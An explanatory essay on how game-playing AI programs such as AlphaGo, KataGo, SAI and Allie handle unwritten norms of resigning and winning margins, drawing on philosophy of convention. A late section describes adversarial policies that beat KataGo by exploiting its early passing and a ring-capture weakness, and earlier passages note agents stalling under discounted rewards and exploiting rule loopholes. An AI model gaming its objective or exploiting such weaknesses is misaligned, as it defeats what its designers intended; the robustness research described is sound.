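# How AI agents learn the unwritten norms of competition and cooperation

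## What unwritten norms are and why objectives omit them

An unwritten norm is a standard of conduct that a community expects and enforces even though no rule or objective states it. Competitive games depend on many such norms. Chess and Go players resign a game they know they have lost. A player who is winning easily does not mock or toy with the loser. Communities also hold views about how large a win should be, though some people consider a crushing score against a novice bad manners and others think it is more insulting to hold back.

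People learn these norms from other people, by example and sometimes through a blunt remark. Programs that learn games seldom learn the norms this way. A designer usually gives the program a number to maximise, such as the share of games won, and the program practises until the number stops rising. This method has produced players stronger than any human at Go, chess and several other games. But it leaves open what such a program does when a person would resign, ease off or stop. The same question arises for programs that race against people, negotiate with them or act on their behalf.

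A learner faces a different task with each of the three examples. Resigning is a visible act that appears in game records. Not humiliating an opponent means refraining from something, so a record of good conduct contains no act to observe. The proper margin is a matter of degree and depends on who is playing whom.

### One Go server's etiquette

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules allow a player to resign at any point but give no guidance on when to do so. KGS, an online Go server, covers this in its *Game Playing Etiquette*. KGS asks players to resign once their chances of winning are clearly remote, so that neither side spends energy on an uninteresting game. It also asks the player who is ahead to be patient with an opponent who plays on, and asks losing players not to let their clock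 run out instead of resigning.

One KGS entry concerns the last phase of the game, when a player who is behind may place stones in the opponent's secure territory and hope for a careless reply. KGS writes that such moves are neither against the rules nor unfair, but "they violate the culture of the game". It addresses humiliation only indirectly, by asking players to use respectful language at all times, thank their opponent at the end, and offer to review the game after beating a clearly weaker player. KGS gives no guidance on the margin of victory, so a win by half a point, the smallest possible under the usual scoring, is as acceptable as a win by eighty.

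The Go server KGS separates etiquette from policy, and its administrators generally take breaches of policy more seriously. KGS's *Escaper FAQ* calls players who leave lost games without resigning "escapers", and an automatic system deals with those who do it often. A sanction is any response that marks conduct as wrong, from a frown to a penalty. A player who drags out a lost game may meet with disapproval, while an escaper may be penalized.

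*Playing games*, the manual of another Go server, OGS, similarly describes playing to the end when sure of defeat as not necessary "(or even courteous)". Go players are less united. In the forum thread *Go Etiquette?* (2015), one player said that people have a right to play on but that most don't use it when far behind. Another thought it rude only if you know the game is over and continue to waste time. A contributor to *Is it rude to play out a ~15 pts loss (at 5k)?* (5k, or 5 kyu, is a middling amateur rank) saw nothing wrong with it, since both sides had agreed to a game and to its time limits. Another player in that thread used to think it rude but changed their mind, because someone who always resigns rarely gets to practise the endgame.

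Beginners may hear the opposite advice. Someone replying in *Etiquette for one of the guaranteed 50 lost games?* told a newcomer basically never to resign, because novices misjudge who is winning. Chess players say much the same in *should i resign in a losing position or just play it*, where they consider resigning a hopeless game respectful but think players who still blunder should carry on. So the norm of resigning applies to players who can tell that a game is over. It is weaker where blunders are common, and some people openly reject it.

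### Convention, social norm and ethos

The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they do not.

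Lewis defines a convention as a regularity of behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and they prefer that all conform provided that nearly all do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked on the same terms, which makes the convention arbitrary. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

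The etiquette of KGS, an online Go server, includes an almost entirely arbitrary norm that Black should open in the upper right corner. A Go board is symmetrical, so any other corner would do as well, but the online dictionaries of corner sequences use that one.

Resignation fits less comfortably, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take two evenly matched players who meet often, each losing half the time. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose the player who is behind still has one chance in twenty of escaping through a blunder, and playing the game out costs each of them 0.04 in boredom. Their average results per game, with A's given before B's, are these:

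| | B resigns lost games | B plays on |
|---|---|---|
| **A resigns lost games** | 0, 0 | −0.07, +0.03 |
| **A plays on** | +0.03, −0.07 | −0.04, −0.04 |

Each player does better by playing on, whatever the other does. But when both play on, their lucky escapes cancel out and the boredom remains, so both end up worse off than if both had resigned. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It contains no convention in Lewis's sense, because neither player wants to conform just because others do. If boredom lowers a player's payoff by more than 0.1, there is no dilemma, but there is still no convention, because the loser gains by resigning whatever anyone else does. The point at which a game counts as over does look conventional, since several thresholds would work and a community has to settle on one.

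In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties social norms to "mixed-motive" games like the one in the table, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain jointly. A rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it if they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation, that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some members respond to the normative expectation only if those other people also want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

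Between them, the two players in *Go Etiquette?* express both beliefs, that most people do resign and that knowingly wasting an opponent's time is rude. The preference is conditional, so the same person might well play on in a club where everybody else did. Under a norm, people also rank the outcomes in the table differently. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, exploiting a cooperative partner third and being exploited last. With that ranking, the best reply is to do what the other player does, whether that is resigning or playing on. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, but it remains one only while each side expects the other to comply.

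Bicchieri also describes how a convention can become a social norm. People have little reason to care about a breach that harms only the person who commits it, but they start to mind, and to blame that person, when it harms them too. An opponent stuck in a game that will not end is harmed in this way.

Lewis expected critics to object that his definition of convention lacked an "ought". He argued that once a convention prevails, anyone who breaks it acts against other people's preferences and their own, and so invites reproach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this establishes only a tendency, since rational agents could keep a convention going without thinking it binding or punishing a breach. Her objection has some force for machines, because two copies of a program could settle into a stable pattern of that kind.

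Formalists in the philosophy of sport, whose leading text is by Bernard Suits, hold that a game consists only of its written rules. Fred D'Agostino objected in 1981 that players also share an ethos, which he defined as the "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how a game's rules apply in concrete circumstances (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport*, 2020). For example, footballers kick the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention. No rule requires this, but a player who carried on would face blame. The ethos also varies with the setting. Amateurs in a casual game often suspend the offside rule, and Go players don't expect beginners to resign.

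Yet resignation is hard to place in D'Agostino's scheme. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, sets out its three classes of conduct: permissible, impermissible but acceptable, and plainly impermissible. A tactical foul can be acceptable though it breaks a rule, because it still counts as part of the game. Playing fifty more moves in a hopeless position breaks no rule, so it is permissible, just as a brilliant sacrifice is. The classes sort kinds of rule-breaking, so they cannot separate courteous play from rude play. Conventionalists more generally allow for norms that supplement the rules, and resignation belongs among these. Their critics point out that describing an ethos does not show it to be any good, since a league whose players spat at opponents whenever possible would also have one.

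Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, start from a shared classification of conduct as wrongful or not wrongful. They study legal order, in which an identifiable institution deliberately chooses the content of that classification and wrongful acts carry a penalty. They note that any order based on social norms also has such a classification. Disapproval, ostracism or a refusal to deal can serve as the penalty, without police or courts.

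Their model shows why the classification has to be public. Two buyers purchase from one seller at price *P*, and the seller can save a cost *c* by delivering badly. A buyer can respond by boycotting the seller for one period. Let δ be the weight the seller gives to next period's profits. A lone boycotter fails to deter the seller if *c* is greater than δ*P*/(1+δ), while two boycotters succeed if *c* is less than 2δ*P*/(1+2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, two boycotters can deter the seller but one can't when the saving is between about 47 and 64. In that range, deterrence depends on the unharmed buyer joining the boycott, which requires both buyers to class the same delivery as wrongful.

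Go players who refuse rematches to someone who drags out lost games are in the same position as the buyers. One refusal has little effect on the offender. A general refusal would hurt, but it requires players to agree on what counts as dragging out a game, and they evidently don't agree on whether playing on when fifteen points behind counts in a game between middling amateurs. KGS's etiquette page gives players a common way to classify such behaviour. Because only administrators and translators can edit that page, the norm of resigning on KGS has moved some way from custom towards law.

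These accounts differ most clearly over sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as patterns that social sanctions and pressure typically keep in place. Hadfield and Weingast treat a penalty as part of legal order. For Lewis, reproach is a by-product of a convention that already sustains itself. Bicchieri treats punishment as optional, because some people comply just because they accept what others expect of them as legitimate. A player who politely resigns to an anonymous stranger they don't expect to meet again looks like evidence for Bicchieri, though boredom could also explain the resignation. The accounts also differ over norms that nobody currently follows. For example, all the players on a server might know the custom of resigning and be willing to follow it if others did, but have come to expect that others won't.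 Bicchieri would say the norm still exists there, but it would no longer be a convention under Lewis's definition.

### Why a score for winning leaves the norm out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. It sometimes receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, which is the agent's objective. In self-play, the agent trains against or together with copies of itself, with no human involved. In imitation learning, the agent learns to predict what people did in recorded situations and then acts the same way.

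For a board game, designers commonly set the reward at +1 for any win, −1 for any loss and 0 for every earlier move. Leaving draws aside, a policy that wins with probability *p* has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This depends only on *p*, so two policies that win equally often have the same expected reward, however differently they behave.

All three examples are ties of this kind. A half-point win and a crushing one both earn +1. Resigning earns −1, and so does losing after fifty hopeless moves. In a won position, a move that ends the game cleanly and one that needlessly prolongs it both lead to +1. Training follows differences in reward, and here there are none. The agent still has to choose, and what decides its choice is accidental from the community's point of view. It may be the random numbers training started from, the order in which a search routine lists its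 moves, or a habit carried over from positions where the choice did affect the result.

Routine engineering choices, made for reasons unrelated to courtesy, can also affect whether an agent stalls or resigns. Many training set-ups discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a loss fifty steps away counts as about −0.61, while a resignation now counts as −1. This gives the agent an unintended reason to stall. A small penalty per move encourages resignation instead. At 0.001 a move, fifty extra moves subtract 0.05 from the agent's reward, so an agent facing that many should resign once its chance of winning falls below 2.5 per cent.

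If an agent is rewarded only for winning, resigning is as good as playing on only when its chance of winning is exactly zero. If any chance remains, playing on has the higher expected reward, so the agent has a reason never to resign against a fallible opponent. The reward doesn't account for the opponent's wasted time. Programmers can add a resignation threshold by hand, but then the agent hasn't learned when to resign. Rewarding the margin of victory would determine how much the agent tries to win by, but crudely, because it would make every extra point worth having whether the opponent is a champion or a child.

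Self-play does not teach an agent the norms its objective omits, because the agent's copies share that objective and have no expectations about manners for it to violate. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can form conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. An agent practising with its own copies may similarly settle on a pattern that works well among them, but there is little reason to expect that pattern to match the one a human community happened to choose.

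A designer could respond by writing more of the norms into the objective, but Sniderman, in *Unwritten Rules*, thinks nobody can spell out all the rules that govern a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher J. S. Russell about an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Louisville's Reddy Mack crossed home plate and then obstructed the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score behind him. The rules prohibited interference by base runners, but Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored. The umpire still called the teammate out. Russell argues that following the letter of the rules would have invited a wrestling match, and the league later closed the gap. An agent whose only objective is to win might well discover Mack's manoeuvre, and it would have no reason to consider the purpose of baseball as the umpire did.

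### Five routes to a norm

Researchers have tried five ways to teach an agent a norm. They code the norm as a reward, have the agent imitate recorded human behavior, keep the agent close to human play while it also tries to win, let it learn from sanctions, or state the norm in words.

Coding a norm as a reward means attaching a number to the conduct, such as a penalty for each collision in a racing game. The number deliberately separates behaviors that would otherwise score the same. The designer must decide what the norm is and how large the penalty for a breach should be, and the agent will commit the breach whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A person who feels bound by a norm does not usually weigh it against gain in this way.

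Imitation spares the designer those decisions, because the records already show when people chose to resign. But the agent copies only the regularity, not the expectations behind it. Prohibitions are even harder to learn because, as Bicchieri points out, observers usually never see the forbidden behaviour and cannot tell from its absence alone whether a prohibition or something else explains it. If nobody taunts in a thousand games, there may be a strict rule against taunting, or the server may have no chat window. Imitation will also reproduce an ethos whether it is good or bad.

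In human-regularised play, an agent pursues reward but incurs a penalty for departing from what people would do. In the simplest form, it maximises its reward minus a constant times its distance from a model of human behaviour. If two actions earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one closer to human behaviour. The constant, which someone has to choose, determines how much reward the agent will give up to act more like people.

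Learning from sanctions is closest to Hadfield and Weingast's account. The agent sees which acts are punished and infers the classification behind the punishments. Normative competence is the ability to infer what a community permits from its conduct and sanctions, and to act on the result. An agent can acquire it only where people punish violations. Go players who only sigh and wait politely for a lost game to end, for example, give an agent very little to learn from.

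Language models learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so it is now practical to give them a norm in words. A model that read KGS's etiquette page would learn to resign when its chances of winning are remote. It would not learn how remote they have to be, that experienced players often exempt beginners, or what winning margin is proper.

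## Go programs: when to resign and how much to win by

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo's training rewarded it only for winning, so it had no reason to resign. Its designers added a rule by hand for when to resign, and designers of later Go programs have done the same.

AlphaGo chose its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. It estimated how good the positions in the tree were and averaged those estimates for each available move. The averages ran from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. AlphaGo resigned when even its best move scored below −0.8, which is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of winning.

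Lee won the fourth game by resignation. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee, playing White, made a brilliant move at 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at 79. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, fifty of its own moves after the mistake. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the version that played Lee as similar in most regards to the one DeepMind had already published. If it kept the same resignation rule, its estimate of its chance of winning must have stayed at 10 per cent or more throughout those fifty moves. The rule depends on the program's own estimate, which can be slow to reflect changes on the board.

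AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned entirely from self-play. Silver and colleagues write that it resigned clearly lost games "to save computation". In its three-day training run, it played 4.9 million games and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. If resigning saved fifty moves in nine games out of ten, it saved nearly three years of search time, summed across many machines.

A program that resigns too readily learns to treat some winnable positions as lost. The software therefore chose the resignation threshold automatically, so that the resigning side could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it gave up. To measure this, the researchers switched resignation off in 10 per cent of the games, let those run to the end, and counted how often a side that would have resigned went on to win.

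KataGo, an open-source program that reached superhuman strength with far less computing power, instead finishes every self-play game in training (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less on each move to finish the game faster. It also keeps fewer of these positions for training as that chance falls, from all of them at 5 per cent to about 55 in 100 at 2.5 per cent and one in ten near zero.

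Wu gives several reasons for having KataGo play its training games to the end instead of resigning. Playing on with less search takes only slightly more computation than resigning, the training data are less biased, and nobody has to monitor how often the program resigns by mistake. A finished game also shows the final score and which player owns each point on the board. KataGo learns to predict both, and when Wu removed those predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also gets some reward for its score as well as for winning, so it can still learn from a game it has already lost.

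On a Go server, a person who played out every lost game would annoy opponents. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so playing on wastes no person's time. AlphaGo Zero's designers and KataGo's designer considered computing time and the quality of the training data, not manners, when deciding whether their programs should resign lost games, and they reached opposite answers.

### Is a threshold a norm?

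A program that resigns when its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent looks much like a player who follows the etiquette of KGS, the Go server that asks people to resign once their chances are clearly remote. The motives overlap somewhat, since KGS wants to save players' energy and DeepMind wanted to save computation, and the human opponent benefits equally in both cases.

KataGo's resignations look less like a human player's when the circumstances change. The program has had several resignation rules. It never resigns in self-play. When a new version plays the current one to earn promotion, a game ends early only if both versions put the losing side's chance below 5 per cent on each of the last five turns. In Wu's test matches against other programs, the threshold was 2 per cent. Wu could change the threshold for each use because nothing else in the program depends on it. People don't usually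 have a separate threshold for each occasion, although their sense of when a game is over does vary with who they are with.

The problem is clearer in handicap games, where the weaker player often takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. White begins well behind and expects to catch up as Black makes mistakes, so nobody thinks White should resign early. A program that calculates its chances as if Black were equally strong may rate the position as hopeless. *Oakfoam early resignation issue in high handicap games* (Lu, 2017) is a user's complaint that the program Oakfoam resigned as White at move 142, which looked far too early when Lu reviewed the game. Lu had seen the same fault in another program, Pachi, where the only fix was to change the resignation threshold. People hold off resigning against weaker opponents without being told to, because they know who they are playing.

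Some older programs, such as the free program GNU Go 3.4, never resigned. Version 3.6 resigned when every condition on a fixed list was met. The first version of the protocol GNU Go used to send its moves to other software had no command for resigning, so version 3.6 could cause problems for software not written to handle a resignation.

In Cristina Bicchieri's account, a social norm of resigning depends on people believing that others resign and that others expect them to do the same. A resignation threshold contains neither belief. AlphaGo would have resigned at an estimated 10 per cent chance of winning and played on at 11 per cent, whether it was in a club where everyone played to the last stone or one where everyone thought playing on was disgraceful. A designer who sets a threshold so that human opponents don't get bored is following the norm on the program's behalf.

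AlphaGo had learned from people who followed the KGS etiquette. Before self-play, its designers trained a network to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong KGS players. But they left out the turns on which a player passed, and the network could only choose among points on the board. It had no way to represent resignation, so it could not learn from those games when to stop playing. The next section covers some chess programs that do learn resignation from human games.

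### Why programs play slack moves

Go players soon noticed that AlphaGo often won by small margins. When it was well ahead, it made moves that gave away points without risking the win. A contributor to *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls these "slack" moves and says Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, makes them too.

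It would be easy to take a slack move for courtesy, but it follows from the objective. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, trace it to training that maximises the chance of winning and takes no account of the score. They model the chance of winning as an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + *x*)))

Here α is the expected lead in points, and *x* is any bonus added to it. For simplicity, α already includes *komi*, the points White receives for moving second, usually 7.5 in computer Go. The number β describes how settled the game is. When β is high, a small lead is nearly decisive.

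If β is 1 and the program leads by ten points, its chance of winning is 0.99995. A careless move that loses two points lowers this to 0.9997, a difference of about 0.0003, which can easily be smaller than the error in the program's estimates. With a one-point lead, the same move would cut the chance of winning from 0.73 to 0.27. So the program plays accurately in close games, but chooses almost at random among safe moves once it is far ahead.

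The curve is just as flat when the program is losing. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) note in *SAI*, a follow-up with the same short name, that such programs also play badly when their chance of winning is very low. A losing program may be unable to tell a stubborn defence from a wasted move, so a low resignation threshold can leave the opponent facing a series of pointless moves before the game ends.

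Giving up points can also be sensible, because a player with a safe lead can simplify the position and accept a smaller win in exchange for less risk. Strong human players do this as well. An observer can't always tell from the score alone whether a player was prudent or careless.

Morandin and colleagues explain why the obvious remedy, rewarding the size of the win, weakens play. A search averages the results of many continuations, so a few huge wins can outweigh many narrow losses. For example, a move that wins by half a point nine times in ten and otherwise loses by half a point averages 0.4 points. A move that wins by 40 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 5 averages 4 points. A program that maximises its average score would choose the second move and lose four games out of five. In the 2019 paper, they also expect training on the raw score to be unstable, because a single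 point can change the winner.

### SAI's variable bonus

Morandin and colleagues built SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence) to play for points while still aiming to win. They started from Leela Zero and changed its network to estimate α and β for each position instead of a single chance of winning. From these two numbers, SAI can calculate its chance of winning with any number of points added to or subtracted from its score.

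A win or a loss doesn't give enough information to determine two numbers, so SAI's training restarts some games from the middle. If one side leads by 12 points, for example, a new game can begin from that position with the komi changed by 12 to give both sides an even chance. SAI then trains on lopsided positions in which every point still matters.

When it plays, SAI imagines a handicap if it is ahead and a bonus if it is behind. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how far this goes. SAI finds the handicap or bonus at which its chance of winning would be

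λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × (its present chance)

and judges each move by its average chance of winning over the whole range from zero to that amount. In the example above, with a ten-point lead and λ at 0.5, the target is about 0.75, which corresponds to a handicap of 8.9 points. The careless two-point move now lowers the average from about 0.97 to 0.86. The ordinary estimate hardly registers this mistake, while SAI's average makes it plain.

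SAI sets the range at the current position and uses it for every continuation it examines. If it recalculated the range during the search, a blunder that put it behind could also earn it a bonus that hid the blunder.

In the 2019 experiments, on a small 9×9 board, a second setting called μ moved the near end of the range away from zero. With both settings at 1, SAI treats every position as exactly even and tries to gain every point it can. Morandin and colleagues had three strong versions play weaker versions and themselves, with 400 games for each pairing and setting. The results for White, averaged over the three strong versions, include these (margins are averages over the games won):

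| Setting | Against the weakest version | Against itself |
|---|---|---|
| No imagined handicap (λ = 0) | won 97.2%, by 7.5 points | won 69.2%, by 8.9 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | won 96.5%, by 16.6 points | won 57.3%, by 13.6 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | won 80.8%, by 31.2 points | won 43.8%, by 15.5 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5, only when its chance is above 50% | won 90.7%, by 36.2 points | won 52.5%, by 22.2 points |

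The setting in the second row more than doubled SAI's winning margin against a weak opponent and lowered its win rate by less than one percentage point. Against an equal opponent, it added under five points to the margin and lowered the win rate by about twelve percentage points. Applying the handicap only when SAI was ahead gave a much better balance between margin and wins, because the handicap no longer made losing positions look better than they were. A 36-point win is very large on a board of 81 points.

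To check that the extra points came from better moves, Morandin and colleagues shuffled 20 wins by Leela Zero and 20 by SAI, all against the same weak opponent, and asked two strong amateurs to assess them without knowing which program had won. The amateurs counted an average winning margin of 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI. They found no point-losing moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. But Leela Zero had won all 200 of the games its sample was drawn from, and SAI had won 194 of its 200.

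The imagined bonus sometimes helped a losing program as well. When White faced two extra black stones and had only 6.5 points of komi, two of the strong versions won less than 5 per cent of their games at the normal setting. With λ at 0.5 they won 12.0 and 22.5 per cent, while the third version didn't improve. Where the method worked, it probably kept SAI playing solid moves until the weaker side made a mistake, which is roughly what a human player giving a handicap tries to do.

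SAI can therefore aim for a larger or smaller win, but a person has to choose the setting. Morandin and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the opponent's strength, but they did not build this. In their matches against strong human players, they set both numbers to zero because they mainly wanted to win, and SAI went back to making slack moves. They wanted larger margins for practical reasons, such as teaching people to play the endgame well. Their reasons did not involve the separate dispute among players over whether a large win is unsporting.

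### KataGo's reward for points

KataGo adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. If *x* is the final margin, positive for a win and negative for a loss, Wu sets the total utility at

sign(*x*) + *c* (2/π) arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but levels off, so it stays between −*c* and *c*. The number *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the margin at which the curve is steepest. Wu began training with *c* at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. With either value, any win is worth more than any loss.

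Under uncertainty the program will still take some risk for points. Let *c* be 0.5, *b* be 19 and *x*₀ be 0. A certain win by half a point is worth 1 + 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(0.5/19), or about 1.008. A win by 19.5 points is worth about 1.254, and a loss by half a point −1.008. Suppose KataGo can swap the certain win for a gamble that brings the bigger win with probability *p* and the narrow loss otherwise. The two options are equal when

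1.254*p* − 1.008(1 − *p*) = 1.008

which gives *p* of about 0.89. KataGo would accept a risk of up to 11 per cent of losing the game in order to win by 19 more points. Few tournament players would take that bet. Under a reward for winning alone, no number of extra points would justify any risk at all.

At the start of each search, KataGo sets *x*₀ to the final margin that its network predicts, so the curve is steepest around that margin. Suppose the network predicts a 40-point win. If *x*₀ were 0, five more points would add only 0.014 to KataGo's utility, because the curve is nearly flat at that margin. With *x*₀ at 40, they add 0.082, and the risk of a half-point loss that KataGo would accept for them rises from about 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. A program that is 40 points behind has the same incentive to lose by 35 instead.

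Because the curve levels off on both sides of *x*₀, KataGo gains little from playing for an unlikely collapse by the opponent. Wu wanted it to improve the score in simple and likely ways. He says the scheme is meant to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and to help it play handicap games. A student who reviews a game with a program that plays slack moves learns bad habits from it.

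Re-centring also means that KataGo keeps playing for more points however far ahead it is. The next few points are worth about as much as in a close game, whoever the opponent is. This is useful for analysis, and it happens to match the attitude of players who think easing off is an insult.

One developer coded a target margin directly into a version of KataGo meant for amateurs, which aims to win by about two points. When its lead is larger than that, it picks moves that lose a limited number of points. Against weaker players it usually wins by more anyway, because it can't find bad enough moves quickly enough to give the lead back. The developer also found it less than ideal to play against because it adapts to whatever the opponent does and steers towards a fixed result, so a close score doesn't mean the game was close.

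### Did KataGo lose by being polite?

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them before counting. This avoids tedious capturing but depends on cooperation. KataGo's published rules include a close version of Japanese scoring that lets two programs settle everything by ordinary moves, without an outside judge. Computer matches more often use Tromp–Taylor rules, under which the board is scored as it stands. Empty points that touch both colours belong to nobody, even if human players would agree that the enemy stones among them are dead.

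Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how this attacker takes a corner for itself, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them but passes instead, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the attacker gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the empty areas where the weak stones remain. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

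In the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, ChristianKl argued that this was to KataGo's credit. He said that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, and that it "aligns with human values" even when this makes it lose. Players on a Go forum complained that a KataGo which captured every dead stone before passing would be no fun to play and worse for analysing games. If they are right, KataGo had learned an unwritten norm and lost to an opponent that exploited it.

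People like KataGo's optional feature that makes it pass more readily when a game seems nearly over. Its training also adds a tiny preference for passing when playing on would lead to the same score.

Wang and colleagues reject the explanation. They had switched off the optional features, and KataGo lost under rules it had trained with and that they had set it to use. The preference for passing doesn't explain the losses either, since it should apply only when passing won't change the score, and here passing changed the winner. One of the paper's authors added in the thread that KataGo's network receives the rules in force as part of its input, and that none of the area-scoring rules KataGo had ever supported would have given it the win in the sample games. Its rules do let it leave some dead stones uncaptured, but only where the surrounding territory would survive any number of enemy moves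 in a row.

Another contributor accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had learned when an early pass loses, because such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to. On this view, the habit of passing early was harmless in training and happened to suit people. Wang and colleagues report an estimate from KataGo's author that games under the rules in question made up between a few per cent and a fifth of training, depending on which small differences one ignores. ChristianKl later added a note that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

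If KataGo had learned to score as people do, it would keep passing even after its search showed that the pass loses under the rules in force. According to the paper, KataGo instead recognises the loss and avoids it when it has enough search. The attack still worked against very small amounts of search, winning 88 per cent of games when KataGo examined eight positions per move and the attacker could simulate it exactly. The evidence therefore favours Wang and colleagues' view that the early pass was a mistake, even though it looked like good manners.

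They also tried a ban on passing. Their modified KataGo could pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the ban also stopped KataGo from passing when it should, as in a *seki*, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. In one such position, the ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to move and lost by 25.5.

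A later attack by Wang and colleagues shows that courtesy does not explain KataGo's wider weakness, since even a polite player would defend a large group of stones. The new program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, with no trick involving passes. It beat the unmodified KataGo in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games, even though KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers learned the method from the game records and used it on KGS to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

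### Programs that play like people

Recent work has returned to human games, this time to make programs more pleasant to play with. *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum announcement, introduced a network that predicts human moves. Users can set it to imitate players of a chosen rank, or professionals from a chosen year as far back as 1800. KataGo's *Extra Networks* dates the network to July 2024 and suggests other uses, such as estimating a player's rank or choosing which mistakes to show a student. In April 2025, KataGo's developers opened a page for special networks outside the main training run.

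*KataGo v1.15.x* offers a way to avoid the fixed two-point win. A program that plays like an average amateur can lose points through typical amateur mistakes, without aiming for a particular score, so its opponent may get a game that is actually close.

A Go program also needs an estimate of its opponent's strength. *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* describes a network that learns to make this estimate from game records. It gives each move a strength score and combines the scores to rate the player. Training teaches the network to score moves by 9-dan amateurs, the highest rank, above those by 8-dans, and so on down. The researchers also added an artificial bottom rank for moves unlike any in the records, because the network might otherwise give a senseless move a high score. A program can then use the rating to adjust its play to the opponent's level.

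This takes account of who is playing, which the objectives of AlphaGo, SAI and KataGo do not, and both the proper margin and the proper moment to resign depend on it. But learning to predict moves on the board teaches a network how people of a given rank play a position, not when they would resign.

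## Chess programs that learn resignation from human games

AlphaGo learned from human games but could not represent resignation. The chess program Allie avoids this problem by treating resignation as one more move. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) aimed to make Allie behave like a person of a chosen strength, making human moves and pausing for thought or resigning when a person would.

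### Resignation as one more move

The chess program Allie processes a game much as a language model processes a sentence. Its vocabulary contains 1,968 possible moves and a few extra symbols, one of which stands for resigning. It reads the moves so far and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games that people played in 2022 on Lichess, a chess website. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes in total. When a player resigned, the correct prediction was the resignation symbol.

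Each game starts with a symbol for each player's rating. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which runs from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best professionals. Few games involve any one exact rating, so Allie learns one symbol for 500 and another for 3000 and blends them. For a player rated *k*, the share of the weak symbol is

γ = (3000 − *k*) / 2500

so a 1500-rated player is 60 per cent weak and 40 per cent strong. If beginners play on in positions where masters resign, Allie has the information it needs to learn the difference.

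Allie also estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). It learns this from the results of the same games, and its input includes the players' ratings. The estimate therefore reflects how people of that strength do from such positions, which can be very different from how a perfect player would do.

When Zhang and colleagues tested resignation, they counted Allie as resigning only if the resignation symbol was more probable than any legal move and the estimated result was below −0.9. If we ignore draws, −0.9 means a 5 per cent chance of winning. AlphaGo's hand-set threshold was 10 per cent. Allie's threshold is also hand-set, but it can only block a resignation that the human records already make the most likely choice.

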